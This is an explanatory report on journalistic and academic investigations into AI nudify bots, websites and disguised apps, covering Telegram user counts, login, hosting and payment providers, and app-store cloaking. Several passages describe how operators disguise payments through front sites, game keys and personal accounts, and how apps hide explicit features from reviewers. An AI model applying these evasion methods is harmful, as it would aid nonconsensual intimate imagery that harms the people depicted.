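# Matt Burgess's investigations into AI nudify apps and deepfake abuse

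## What nudify services are, and the Telegram bots Burgess counted

A nudify service is a website, app or bot that uses artificial intelligence to turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a nude or sexual image. The person in the photo has usually not agreed to this and may never find out. Researchers class the results as nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent, whether filmed, photographed or computer-generated. Many operators openly market their services as undressing tools, mostly to men and mostly with pictures of women. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also covers general photo editors, face-swap apps and virtual try-on programs for clothes, because people use them to make the same kinds of images where developers have left out safeguards.

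Matt Burgess has been a senior writer on the security desk of the technology magazine WIRED since October 2021 (Ahmed, 2021, *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*). He covers information security, privacy and data regulation in Europe, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Matt Burgess* page. In October 2024 he published a count of nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram, and he has also reported on the companies that provide login, hosting and payment services to nudify websites. In 2026 WIRED reported on everyday apps that hid deepfake tools.

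### How the software makes an image

A nudify tool produces an image that joins a real face from a photo to an invented nude body. The photo holds no information about what is under the person's clothing, so the tool generates a guess based on the nude pictures its developers used to train it.

*Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) describes how one early family of these programs worked. The software used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, in which one produces pictures and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. Its developers trained it on images of clothed and naked women. Given a new photo, the program identified the clothes, marked where body parts should be, and painted them in. Once trained, it could process photos of new women without retraining. It did not work on men because it had learned to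 produce only female bodies.

A face swap instead starts from an existing pornographic picture or video and replaces the performer's face with the target's. The body is real, but it belongs to the performer, who has not agreed to the new image either.

Newer models can replace the whole original scene. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request such images, and found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they attributed to AI. They separated "undress" edits, which change only the clothed area of a real photo, from images in which the model generates the whole scene around the target. Videos made up 34% of the collection. Most lasted five to eight seconds, and the typical starting point was one harmless photo and a line of text.

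A photo that has been partly edited can be harder to prove fake than one generated entirely by AI. When Cui and colleagues ran their images through a commercial detector of AI-generated pictures, it classified 2,363 undress edits as real because the faces and backgrounds were real. The researchers had to train a second detector to catch them. A victim's friends or employer have no such detector. VICE's *‘Nudify’ Deepfake Bots on Telegram Are Up to 4 Million Monthly Users* quotes Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, as saying that fake images of this kind can cause trauma, humiliation, fear and shame.

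### From the first deepfakes to a bot on Telegram

In late 2017, the news site Motherboard found a pornographic video with a well-known actress's face placed onto it. The word "deepfake" comes from the user name of the person who claimed responsibility, according to Malwarebytes' *“Nudify” deepfake bots remove clothes from victims in minutes* (2024). Face-swap tools of that period required real technical skill, so a small number of people made most of the videos, and most of the targets were famous women.

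DeepNude was a program for Windows and Linux computers that "stripped" photos of women without requiring any skill from the user. It went on sale on 23 June 2019, and within days it had drawn more than 500,000 visitors to its website and 95,000 downloads. After Vice published an article about it, the creators withdrew the program within 24 hours and announced that nobody else would get the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020). Ajder and colleagues found that the creators nevertheless sold the DeepNude licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 less than a month later, on 19 July 2019, and that other people reverse-engineered the software and posted improved copies online.

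By then someone had already put similar software on Telegram. A Telegram bot is an automated account that responds to messages, so a user could send it a photo and receive the altered picture as a reply. The bot that Ajder and colleagues investigated for Sensity, a company that detects deepfakes, launched on 11 July 2019, less than two weeks after DeepNude went offline. They judged that it probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The operator's servers processed the photos, so users no longer needed a computer with a powerful graphics card and could use a phone instead. The basic service was free, but users could buy "premium coins" to skip the queue and remove the watermark.

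Ajder and colleagues counted 104,852 altered photos that users had shared on two affiliated Telegram channels by the end of July 2020. A few appeared to show girls under 18. In a poll posted by the bot's operator, 70% of respondents said they targeted private individuals, and 16% named celebrities. People soon began quoting the image count as a count of women, as the Sensity report's own summary does, although one woman may appear in several pictures. The count also leaves out images that users kept or sent privately. New Zealand's Classification Office gives a figure of more than 680,000 women for the same bot and treats the 104,852 as those whose images became public.

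Sensity passed its findings to Telegram before publication and got no reply. It later updated its online summary to say that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram.

### The October 2024 count

Burgess returned to the subject four years later in a WIRED investigation, which the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024) dates to 15 October 2024. He identified at least 50 Telegram bots whose operators claimed to produce explicit photos or videos of people in a few clicks. Telegram displays a monthly user count for each bot, and these figures added up to more than 4 million. Burgess also found at least 25 supporting channels, where operators announced new features and sold access, with more than 3 million members combined.

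The users were unevenly spread across the bots. Xataka On's *Telegram’s Other Big Problem Has Nothing to Do With Russia* (2024) reported that two bots listed about 400,000 monthly users each and fourteen others listed more than 100,000 each. Those sixteen bots account for at least 2.2 million of the total, which leaves the remaining thirty-odd with at most about 50,000 each on average.

Almost all of the bots charged for images. Users paid with "tokens" they bought in advance, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. Some operators also made users accept terms that forbade uploading a photo without the subject's consent, but Candid.Technology's *50 Telegram bots are serving explicit deepfakes to 4 million people* found no sign that anyone enforced those terms.

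*Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes a later review of such bots, which Jarvis carried out over two weeks in June 2026 for the Centre for Information Resilience, a British investigative group. New users typically saw a menu, a credit balance and a request for a photo. The first few credits were often free, and operators gave more for daily visits and for bringing in friends. Many bots took payment in Telegram Stars, the app's own currency, which lets buyers pay without giving the bot a name or card details. None of the bots meaningfully checked whether the person in the photo had consented.

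Telegram does more than host the bots. Henry Ajder, who led the 2020 research, told WIRED that it also provides the search function people use to find them, the system they run on, and the channels where users share the pictures. A website operator has to get these services from several companies.

### What four million monthly users can show

Four million monthly users is not four million people. Telegram's figures belong to individual bots, and adding them up counts a person once for every bot that person used. Malwarebytes noted at the time that there was no sure way to work out the number of unique users. The figures do set limits, though. If everybody who used any of the bots also used the biggest one, the true number would be about 400,000. If nobody used more than one, it would be the full 4 million. (Both limits assume one account per person.)

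No one knows where in that range the true figure falls, but there are reasons to think the overlap is considerable. Free starting credits give users a reason to try a second bot when they run out on the first, and Jarvis found public posts in which users listed links to several bots. Ajder and colleagues had the same problem in 2020. The seven channels around the bot they studied had 103,585 members in total, but the largest had only 45,615, and the researchers warned that many people had probably joined more than one.

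Fifty bots may not mean fifty separate businesses. Jarvis saw apparently separate bots with the same menus, prices and error messages, which may point to a shared supplier. He also cites a January 2026 WIRED report that some of the larger deepfake websites sell other operators access to their image generators. He considers this pattern plausible but does not claim that it holds for every bot.

Some of the bots may also have produced nothing. According to Malwarebytes, criminals had noticed the demand and were running bots that did not work or returned poor images. The user figures still include customers of fraudulent bots, and presumably also people who opened a working bot out of curiosity and left without uploading a photo.

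All of this lowers the figure. But WIRED looked only at English-language bots, as Deccan Herald noted, and in the 2020 poll of more than 7,200 users, 70% said they were in Russia or another former Soviet country. A search in Russian might have found another market of unknown size, so 4 million could be too high for the bots Burgess found but too low for Telegram as a whole.

The number of victims cannot be calculated from the number of users. VICE observed that the 2020 bot had roughly one woman per user and that there were now 4 million users, but multiplying these figures would not give a valid estimate. The earlier ratio compared the number of members in some channels with the number of pictures posted in two of them. These numbers have no fixed relationship, since one user can target a whole school class and another can target nobody. Estimating victims requires a different method, such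 as a survey. UN News (2026) reported on one such study, in which the UN's children's agency, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT surveyed 11 countries. They estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That estimate covers every kind of tool and excludes adults, so it can't be used to check WIRED's figure.

The count does support a claim about growth, though the exact multiple is uncertain. Ajder told WIRED that the numbers pointed to an "orders-of-magnitude increase" in people using these tools. The fairest comparison is between channel members in both years, because both totals contain the same double counting. Membership rose from about 104,000 in 2020 to more than 3 million in 2024, or 29 times as many. Some of that rise comes from the wider search, since Sensity studied the channels around a single bot and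 Burgess looked for all he could find. Even so, each of the two largest bots in 2024 had about four times as many monthly users as the whole 2020 network had members.

### Telegram's removals since 2024

Telegram was already under scrutiny when WIRED contacted it. French police had arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and South Korea had opened an inquiry into sexual deepfakes on the app in September. After WIRED got in touch, Telegram removed 75 bots and channels. Burgess had found at least 50 bots and at least 25 channels, the same total, so Telegram seems to have deleted only the ones he had reported to it. New bots soon appeared.

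Telegram's terms already prohibited illegal pornographic material in public parts of the app, including bots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, citing WIRED's investigation, concluded that Telegram appeared to remove nudify bots only after the media alerted it. A later case was similar. For its article *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos*, 404 Media asked Telegram about a video bot with more than 150,000 monthly users. Telegram replied, asked for the bot's name and removed it, but only after the article was published.

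Some evidence suggests that Telegram acts more often than this. Jarvis found bots with serial numbers in their names, running into the thirties, and took the numbers as a rough tally of earlier versions that Telegram had removed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue noticed that people who publish lists of such bots keep having to update them. If these readings are right, Telegram has been deleting nudify bots fairly steadily, without a reporter prompting each deletion. But operators can easily replace a deleted bot, because their code, customer records and image generator generally sit on other companies' servers, and a new bot can connect to all of them.

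The bots were still in demand in 2026. *Harassment as Infrastructure* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, examined 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels and found nearly 25,000 users trading intimate images without consent. The Decoder reported that 19% of the disguised links members shared there led to nudify bots.

The most recent count comes from Denmark, where the campaign group Digitalt Ansvar ("Digital Responsibility") announced in September 2026 that it had found 36 Telegram bots able to make nude images and videos of real people, according to B.T.'s *Chatbots på Telegram kan lave seksuelt materiale med få klik* (2026). Users upload a picture and choose from a menu of sexual and humiliating scenes; one bot offered 165 different video scenes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found 36 bots in a separate survey earlier that year. Neither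 count is evidence of a decline from the 50 bots WIRED found, because the three groups searched in different ways and none of them claimed a complete list.

Six of the 36 bots in the Danish group's study disappeared while it was under way. Digitalt Ansvar reported the bots to Telegram only afterwards, citing the company's own terms and Danish criminal law, so its complaint did not cause those six removals. Telegram's own moderators may have removed them, which would count modestly in the company's favour, although the other 30 bots were still available when the study ended.

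Operators plan for their bots to be removed. Several of the bots Jarvis reviewed directed users to a permanent website, which Telegram cannot take down, that would send them to the next bot if the current one disappeared.

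## The login buttons, hosts and payment services behind nudify websites

A nudify website needs a domain name, servers, and ways for customers to open accounts and pay. Its operator gets most of these from ordinary technology companies, often against those companies' rules. Burgess wrote about the login buttons for WIRED in August 2024 and about hosting, traffic and payments in July 2025.

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 nudify websites, which together had averaged 40.1 million visitors a month since December. That is about ten times the monthly users of the Telegram bots Burgess counted in 2024, though the comparison is rough because the methods and years differ.

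### Logging in with Google, Apple or Discord

WIRED's August 2024 investigation found that 16 of the largest nudify websites let people log in with an existing account from another company. Google's login system appeared on all 16 sites, Discord's on 13 and Apple's on six, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. WIRED also found logins from Twitter (now X), the membership platform Patreon and the messaging app Line.

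This arrangement, single sign-on, works in the same way on a nudify site as on a shop's website. With Google as the example, the steps are:

1. The site's operator opens a developer account and registers the site. Google issues an identifier and a secret key for the site, and records the web address to which it should return users.
2. A visitor clicks the Google button. The site sends the visitor's browser to a Google page, along with the site's identifier.
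3. The visitor logs in on Google's page, so the nudify site never sees the password.
4. Google sends the browser back to the recorded address with a one-time code. The site exchanges the code and its secret key for confirmation of who the visitor is, usually with an email address, and opens an account.

Google therefore takes part in every login and has the site's address on file. If it cancels the identifier, the button stops working for all the site's users.

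A Google or Apple login button helps the operator by making it easy for visitors to open an account before they buy credits. It also puts a familiar logo on the page, which WIRED said gave the sites a "veneer of credibility". The logo may lead some visitors to think Google or Apple has approved the site.

When WIRED contacted the companies, Apple and Discord said they had removed the developer accounts connected to the websites. Google said it would act against developers when it found violations of its terms. Patreon said it prohibited accounts that allow people to create explicit imagery. Line was investigating but would not discuss specific websites, and X did not reply.

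Losing a login button only inconveniences an operator. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 popular nudify websites page by page in July 2024, without uploading any photos. They found that sites with these buttons also let people register by email, and that four sites let visitors start generating images without logging in. An operator who loses a developer account can also try to open another under a different name.

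In the month before WIRED's story, Gibson and colleagues found Google login on 12 of their 20 sites, Discord login on four and Apple login on three. In July 2025, the researcher Santiago Lakatos and Indicator, a two-person publication that investigates online deception, found Google login on 53 of 85 sites. (Some accounts of Burgess's article on their work give 54.) That December, Indicator (2025) found Google login on six of ten leading sites.

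In all three counts, about 60% of the sites had Google's login. The samples differ, so small changes could be hidden, but there is no sign that Google's login became rarer after August 2024. The two later counts cover only Google, so they can't show whether the removals by Apple and Discord lasted.

### Traffic and revenue

Lakatos and Indicator reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand, inspected their source code and gathered traffic data from outside services. Burgess reported the results in WIRED in July 2025. The sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month, and the researchers estimated that the business could be making up to $36 million a year. Indicator believed this was the first estimate of the industry's overall turnover.

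Dividing $36 million by a year's total of 222 million monthly visitors gives about 16 cents per visitor. At that rate, only one visitor in about 60 would need to buy a $9.99 bundle of credits, a typical starting price in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey. This average is unreliable because $36 million is the top of the estimate and the revenue and traffic figures may not cover the same sites. If the revenue came from a smaller group, those sites earned more per visitor.

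The prices and commissions that sites advertise also indicate how much money is involved. Gibson and colleagues found that the cheapest paid plans cost an average of 31 cents an image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. Eight of the 20 sites they studied ran affiliate schemes, in which a promoter receives a share of what referred customers spend. The six that disclosed the share offered between 25% and 50%.

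The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later found one website claiming to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. If the claim is true, customers referred by affiliates spent at least $6.5 million on that site alone. The site doesn't specify the period, and its operators have a reason to exaggerate because a high figure helps them recruit affiliates. Still, the claim makes an industry total in the tens of millions of dollars easier to believe.

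As with the Telegram bots, there may be fewer businesses than websites. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold access to their image generators for $20 to $299 a month so that other people could open their own sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 busy sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared the same browser-tab icon, and other groups that shared servers or support email addresses. These are signs of common ownership, although resellers using the same software might also share an icon.

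The traffic's growth rate is hard to determine. The 40.1 million monthly visitors in early 2026 are more than twice the 18.5 million in Indicator's analysis, but the list of websites was also more than twice as long, and both totals average about 220,000 visitors per site. Indicator's December check of ten sites found just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than the same sites had six months earlier.

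### How the sites take payment

Most large payment companies forbid sales of nonconsensual sexual images, and many refuse adult services altogether. Cryptocurrency avoids these restrictions because customers can send it directly to the operator. Of the 20 sites in the 2024 study by Gibson and colleagues, 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else. Four sites offered a 10% to 20% discount for using it. But many potential customers own no cryptocurrency, so operators also look for ways to take cards and app payments without the payment company noticing what they sell.

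Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, published in February 2024, traced several of these methods across four linked nudify services. In one, customers who chose to pay by card were sent to a different website, whose name suggested an ordinary AI photo generator, and paid there. Another of these front sites was made to look like a computer repair shop. The payment company was dealing with a business that looked harmless and might never learn about the nudify site.

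The operators also disguised sales as video game purchases. A customer would buy a particular game key on G2A, a large online marketplace, and receive image credits from the nudify service. On a similar marketplace, one account sold credits around 200 times in a week, labelling them as a "VIP Member" package.

To arrange such payments, the services employed "dealers", who answered customers in chat at any hour and gave them links to accounts that the websites did not advertise. Some were individuals' PayPal accounts, where a payment for credits would look like a transfer between two people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found a dealer network in 2026, on a site with more than a million visitors a month. The operators recruited dealers through a public Google form and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for handling payments through personal accounts on services such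 as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut.

Intermediary companies make paying easier. The customer enters a card number at a normal checkout, often with a Visa logo. The intermediary charges the card, converts the money into cryptocurrency and sends that to the nudify site. The customer's bank may see only a payment to the intermediary, so it has little chance to identify and block the nudify site.

Lakatos and Indicator reported that some of the 85 sites used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through an intermediary, Luxury Fintech. Indicator said it had received a threat of a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates over the article.

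At least four of the 28 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed more closely accepted Telegram Stars, as do many nudify bots on Telegram. People can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so both companies may handle payments that end up with nudify services, even though they ban nudify apps.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's automated search found references to Square on 39 of the 181 nudify sites, to Stripe on 25 and to PayPal on 20. The researchers did not test whether these payment options worked. Some operators may display the names only to reassure customers, so a company's logo on a site does not prove that the company processes its payments. The institute said it had no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about this use of their services.

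After Bellingcat told companies what it had found, G2A suspended the sellers and reported them to the authorities, and Patreon suspended an account. A PayPal account, a Stripe account and a site built on Shopify also stopped working after Bellingcat contacted those companies. But the operators had many other ways to take payments. Two of the services had offered more than a dozen methods between them, depending on the customer's country, and had been rotating them for months.

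### Hosting and delivery

A hosting company runs the servers that hold a website's files. Many sites also use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of pages in many places so they load quickly. Cloudflare runs one of the largest of these networks, and also protects sites against attackers who try to knock them offline by flooding them with traffic. Visitors connect to Cloudflare's servers rather than the host's, so outsiders often can't tell which company hosts the site.

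Lakatos and Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites they studied. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it studied used Cloudflare and another 28 used Vercel, which hosts web applications. In each sample, about three-quarters of the sites therefore depended on two companies. The registrar Namecheap had sold 65 of the 181 domain names.

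Google also served many of the 181 sites, mainly by issuing security certificates, which browsers use to set up encrypted connections. It had issued them to 58% of the sites. These certificates are free and issued automatically with very little identity checking, so they are weaker evidence of a business relationship than a developer account or a paid hosting contract.

A study published in September 2026 found a similar set of companies behind websites that publish abusive images. Sarah Morgan and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, mostly female celebrities. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reported that the researchers identified five dominant providers: Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap,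 WordPress and, for email, Proton. The study covered sites where people view the images and did not measure who supplies the tools that make them.

Of the 88 sites, 38 were wholly or mainly devoted to this material. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), Google had issued security certificates for 31 of the 38, and Cloudflare made up 33 of the 43 hosting services that the researchers identified and 34 of the 54 content delivery services. (The totals exceed 38 because one site can use several providers.) Cloudflare's hosting count may be too high because a tool that looks up a site's address can mistake the company's delivery network for the host.

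### Who is responsible

The providers mostly point to their terms of service. Cole noted that Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, Proton and WordPress all forbid customers from using their services for illegal activity. Google told her that it blocks advertising on sites with nonconsensual explicit content or suspends the advertising accounts, but that it could not investigate the study's claims without the sites' names. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not respond to her.

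WordPress argued instead that its software is free for anyone to install and that WordPress.org does not host websites, so it has no control over what independent sites publish. Farid answered that WordPress.com, a separate service run by Automattic, does host sites. Both statements are correct. The important question for each abusive site is whether it runs on Automattic's servers, and finding WordPress software on the site does not answer it.

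Critics reply that rules mean little while the service continues. Morgan said providers should "cut the distribution supply" and stop enabling the sites. Gibson and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that login and payment companies could search for nudify sites themselves, because the sites advertise with recognisable phrases such as "AI undressing". They added that the search would have to distinguish abusive services from general image generators and consensual sexual content.

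How much a provider can be expected to know depends on the service. A payment company dealing with a fake computer repair shop has been deceived, and Google can reasonably ask for a list of sites when a study doesn't include one. That request is less reasonable for login buttons, because each site must register with Google before using one. Google therefore already has the addresses and could check them without journalists' help.

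Indicator's experience suggests that finding the sites is a bigger obstacle than deciding what to do about them. In its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, Indicator said that no company had ever disputed its findings on nudify services, and that companies typically moved quickly to remove the advertisements, apps and other material it had found. An awards entry presents a publication's work favourably, but Apple, Discord, Patreon and G2A all responded to reporters in much the same way.

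Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains, according to Novaknown. The company therefore has a working process for cutting off customers on a large scale over one kind of sexual abuse. The figures do not show how many complaints it received about nudify sites, or whether it restricted any of them in other ways.

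Researchers are less sure how much a wider withdrawal would achieve. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue argues that a few companies, above all Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google, could disrupt much of the market by acting. It also warns that operators build their sites with standard tools that let them switch suppliers quickly, so providers would have to coordinate and sustain their efforts.

The best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography, also one of the largest, closed in 2025. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that the material survived the closure. Nudify services may be somewhat easier to disrupt, because they need a steady way to collect money as well as web hosting.

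## Everyday apps that hid deepfake tools

Apple's and Google's app stores distribute an app, list it in search results and handle payment, which spares a nudify operator much of the trouble of running a website. Both companies prohibit nudify apps, so an operator who wants these advantages has to hide what the app does.

On 2 November 2026 WIRED published an investigation into more than 400 connected apps and web domains, drawing on research by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics. Many were presented as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or workout coaches. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that under certain conditions the apps opened a generator that could put a person from any uploaded photo into sexual images and videos. Some of the ready-made scenes showed sexual assault.

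### How the researchers traced the network

Bouchaud's team started from thousands of Facebook and Instagram video ads that contained explicit deepfakes and led to ordinary-looking pages in the two app stores. 林 (2026) explained in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that the team then analysed the code of a Google Play app that offered to change people's hairstyles and outfits. When the researchers installed it from its normal store page, the app did what its description promised. People who came through a Meta ad could get a different web page inside the app, with tools for making sexual images.

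Settings on the related websites connected this app to others, and the team identified 444 app records. Maël Le Touz of the security firm Infoblox found almost 500 linked domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026).

The 444 apps were never all available at once. On 11 September 2026, the team could find 27 of them on Google Play and 21 in Apple's App Store, or about one in nine. Bouchaud's analysis of domain registrations indicates that the apps began appearing in late 2025 and multiplied in spring 2026. At one point that spring, the network was registering about 30 app websites a week, so losing any single app would have done the operator little harm.

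Bouchaud believes one operator ran the whole network. WIRED linked the network to Chinese developers and to KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong, which did not answer WIRED's questions. After WIRED got in touch, public connections between the company and the tools seemed to disappear.

### Cloaking and its unknown triggers

Cloaking means showing reviewers harmless content while showing some users something else. In this network, each newly downloaded app sent a server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then returned either the harmless version or the explicit one, so an app-store reviewer could open a pet-portrait app and see only pet portraits.

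The pet app that WIRED described sold 130 "coins" for about $4, for turning a pet into a humanlike character. Its hidden section separately sold "diamonds" for sexual images.

Arriving through one of the network's Meta ads appeared to trigger the explicit version, but Gangwar (2026) noted in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers had no definitive list of triggers. This makes the network's audience hard to measure. People had downloaded the 27 Google Play apps more than 350,000 times, but some of them may have wanted a pet portrait and never seen the explicit version.

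### Does Apple's explanation answer the criticism?

Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it and did not comment. Apple removed 19 after WIRED sent it the associated domains. Apple spokesperson Adam Dema said the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that their developers had later changed the website that supplied the content.

This account of how the apps got into the store is plausible because many apps load pages from a developer's own server, and the developer can change those pages after Apple's review without submitting a new version.

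Apple's "bait-and-switch" explanation doesn't account for why the apps stayed in its store. Apple told WIRED that it had suspended tens of thousands of apps for this tactic over the past year, so it knew the tactic well. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads*, Apple had given WIRED much the same explanation in August 2026 for another app, which had run Meta ads showing a deepfake of a woman who closely resembled a US politician.

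A second review after release would catch a developer who changes the content for everyone. But if the server chooses a version for each user, as Bouchaud found, an Apple employee who reopens the app may get the pet portraits again. To find the hidden version, Apple would have to install apps the way customers do, including through ads.

Apple could also have looked for evidence outside the apps. The ads were public and led directly to store pages. On Google Play, a user had warned in a review of one of the most popular apps that it contained templates for making child sexual abuse material. AI Forensics, a nonprofit with no access to Apple's records, connected hundreds of apps by comparing website settings.

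Apple appears to have found few of these apps itself. Bouchaud's team counted 21 in the App Store in September, and Apple removed 19 after WIRED's enquiry. The 19 may not all be among the 21, because new apps kept appearing. Google, by contrast, had already removed most of the apps in its own store by then.

Apple had tightened its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, asked it about a separate study. The new rules explicitly ban apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and strengthen the ban on hidden features. Apple now has clearer grounds for removing an app, but its staff still have to find the hidden feature.

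### What other researchers found in the stores

By early 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could undress women in photos, according to its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. After the group published a second study in April, Apple removed 15 of the apps it had flagged and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

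These removals seemed to have an effect. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for words common in the apps' marketing. When it repeated the searches in June, the apps no longer came up, and it concluded that both companies had acted.

By contrast, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported in October that a child's accounts could reach 135 apps capable of making nude or sexual images. The group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 apps from each, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Both stores also showed the boy's accounts ads for such apps.

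The choice of search words probably explains much of the difference. By October both stores were blocking four of the 14 terms, all of them explicit, and Apple blocked a fifth. Most of the others were everyday phrases for editing photos or making videos. Apple and Google seem to have blocked the obvious searches but left many apps with the same abilities in the results for ordinary ones. Some of the 135 may also have been new since June.

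Parental controls made little difference because both companies base age ratings on what developers declare about their own apps. A developer who hides an app's sexual functions will also get it a child-friendly rating. Many of the disguised apps in WIRED's investigation were rated for all ages.

After Apple and Google removed some of the 135 apps from their stores, the copies on the test phones kept working. Anyone who has already installed a nudify app can presumably keep using it until the operator's server shuts down.

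### Face-swap apps without safeguards

Many apps can make these images without any cloaking, because their developers never added a filter. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) collected 420 apps by searching both stores for face-swap tools, and could test 155 of them. Most of the rest did not let users combine two pictures they chose, had disappeared or did not work.

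For each app, the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body. They used four pairs of AI-generated images, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%), and 30 apps refused every attempt. The other 16 blocked only some swaps. Eight of those allowed swaps only for people with dark skin, which suggests that their nudity filters worked less well on dark skin.

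None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, so a reviewer who relied on them could not have told the 109 from the 30. A few apps warned against explicit uploads but completed the swap anyway.

The defence Apple gave for the disguised apps is much weaker here. Nothing suggests that these developers removed a filter after approval, and a reviewer could have found that there was no filter by uploading one test image. On iPhones, 80% of the tested apps allowed every swap, compared with 59% on Android. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's policy may explain the gap, since it required developers of generative AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule at the time. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the developers, Apple and Google were all failing to take the necessary precautions.

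### Why downloads and revenue do not measure abuse

The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the 135 apps in the October study had a combined 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These figures cover the companies' overall app businesses, so they don't show how many people made sexual images or how much anyone paid to do so.

A general photo or video editor may have tens of millions of users who restore old family pictures or put a friend's face on a film poster. If the app can also digitally undress a stranger, the total includes all its downloads and subscriptions. The 135 apps average about 41 million downloads each, far more than the 350,000 combined Google Play downloads of the network's 27 disguised apps.

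Gangwar reported that the 38 or so apps the watchdog found earlier in 2026 had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The watchdog's October list had fewer than four times as many apps, but 11 times the downloads and 32 times the revenue. Abuse is unlikely to have grown that much in six months. The October searches used more general terms, which probably brought in some very large apps.

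The 109 unsafe apps in the face-swap study had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to*, but demand for abuse may not have driven most of those downloads. Daffalla and colleagues found no statistical link between an app's popularity and whether it blocked nude images. If most people had downloaded the apps for abuse, the ones without filters would probably be more popular.

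The totals indicate how many people have access to such a tool, often without knowing it. To measure abuse, researchers would need records of what users upload and generate, which only the developers and their suppliers hold.

### Advertising on Meta

Advertising matters more to a disguised app than to a nudify website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest nudify websites, since most visitors typed in the address or used a search engine. Few people would look for a nudify tool among pet portrait apps, so the operator of a disguised app has to use ads to tell customers what it does.

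Meta bans ads for nudify services and announced in June 2025 that it was building new technology to detect them. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Indicator found at least 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms between February and early September for websites that promised to undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on 1,616.

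Indicator reported that these ads had reached millions of people. At least 5,909 of them, just over half, should have been the easiest to stop because they promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta.

Indicator's count is a minimum. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 ads since January that fitted the pattern of the disguised-app network alone. Meta says it removed more than 340,000 nudify ads between November and January, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. The counts cover different advertisers and use different methods, so they can't show whether the problem is growing. They also don't show how many of the advertised tools work. An earlier Indicator audit, *meta is still running thousands of ads for ai nudifiers*, found that some ads seemed to lead to scams that never produced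 the promised images.

Advertisers also disguise the ads themselves. In the August case, most of the videos opened with a harmless picture, such as a beach or waterfall, before switching to explicit material. Meta said it knew this trick and blocked many ads that used it. But the Facebook page behind the ads was new and had no followers, which a reviewer could have noticed without watching the videos.

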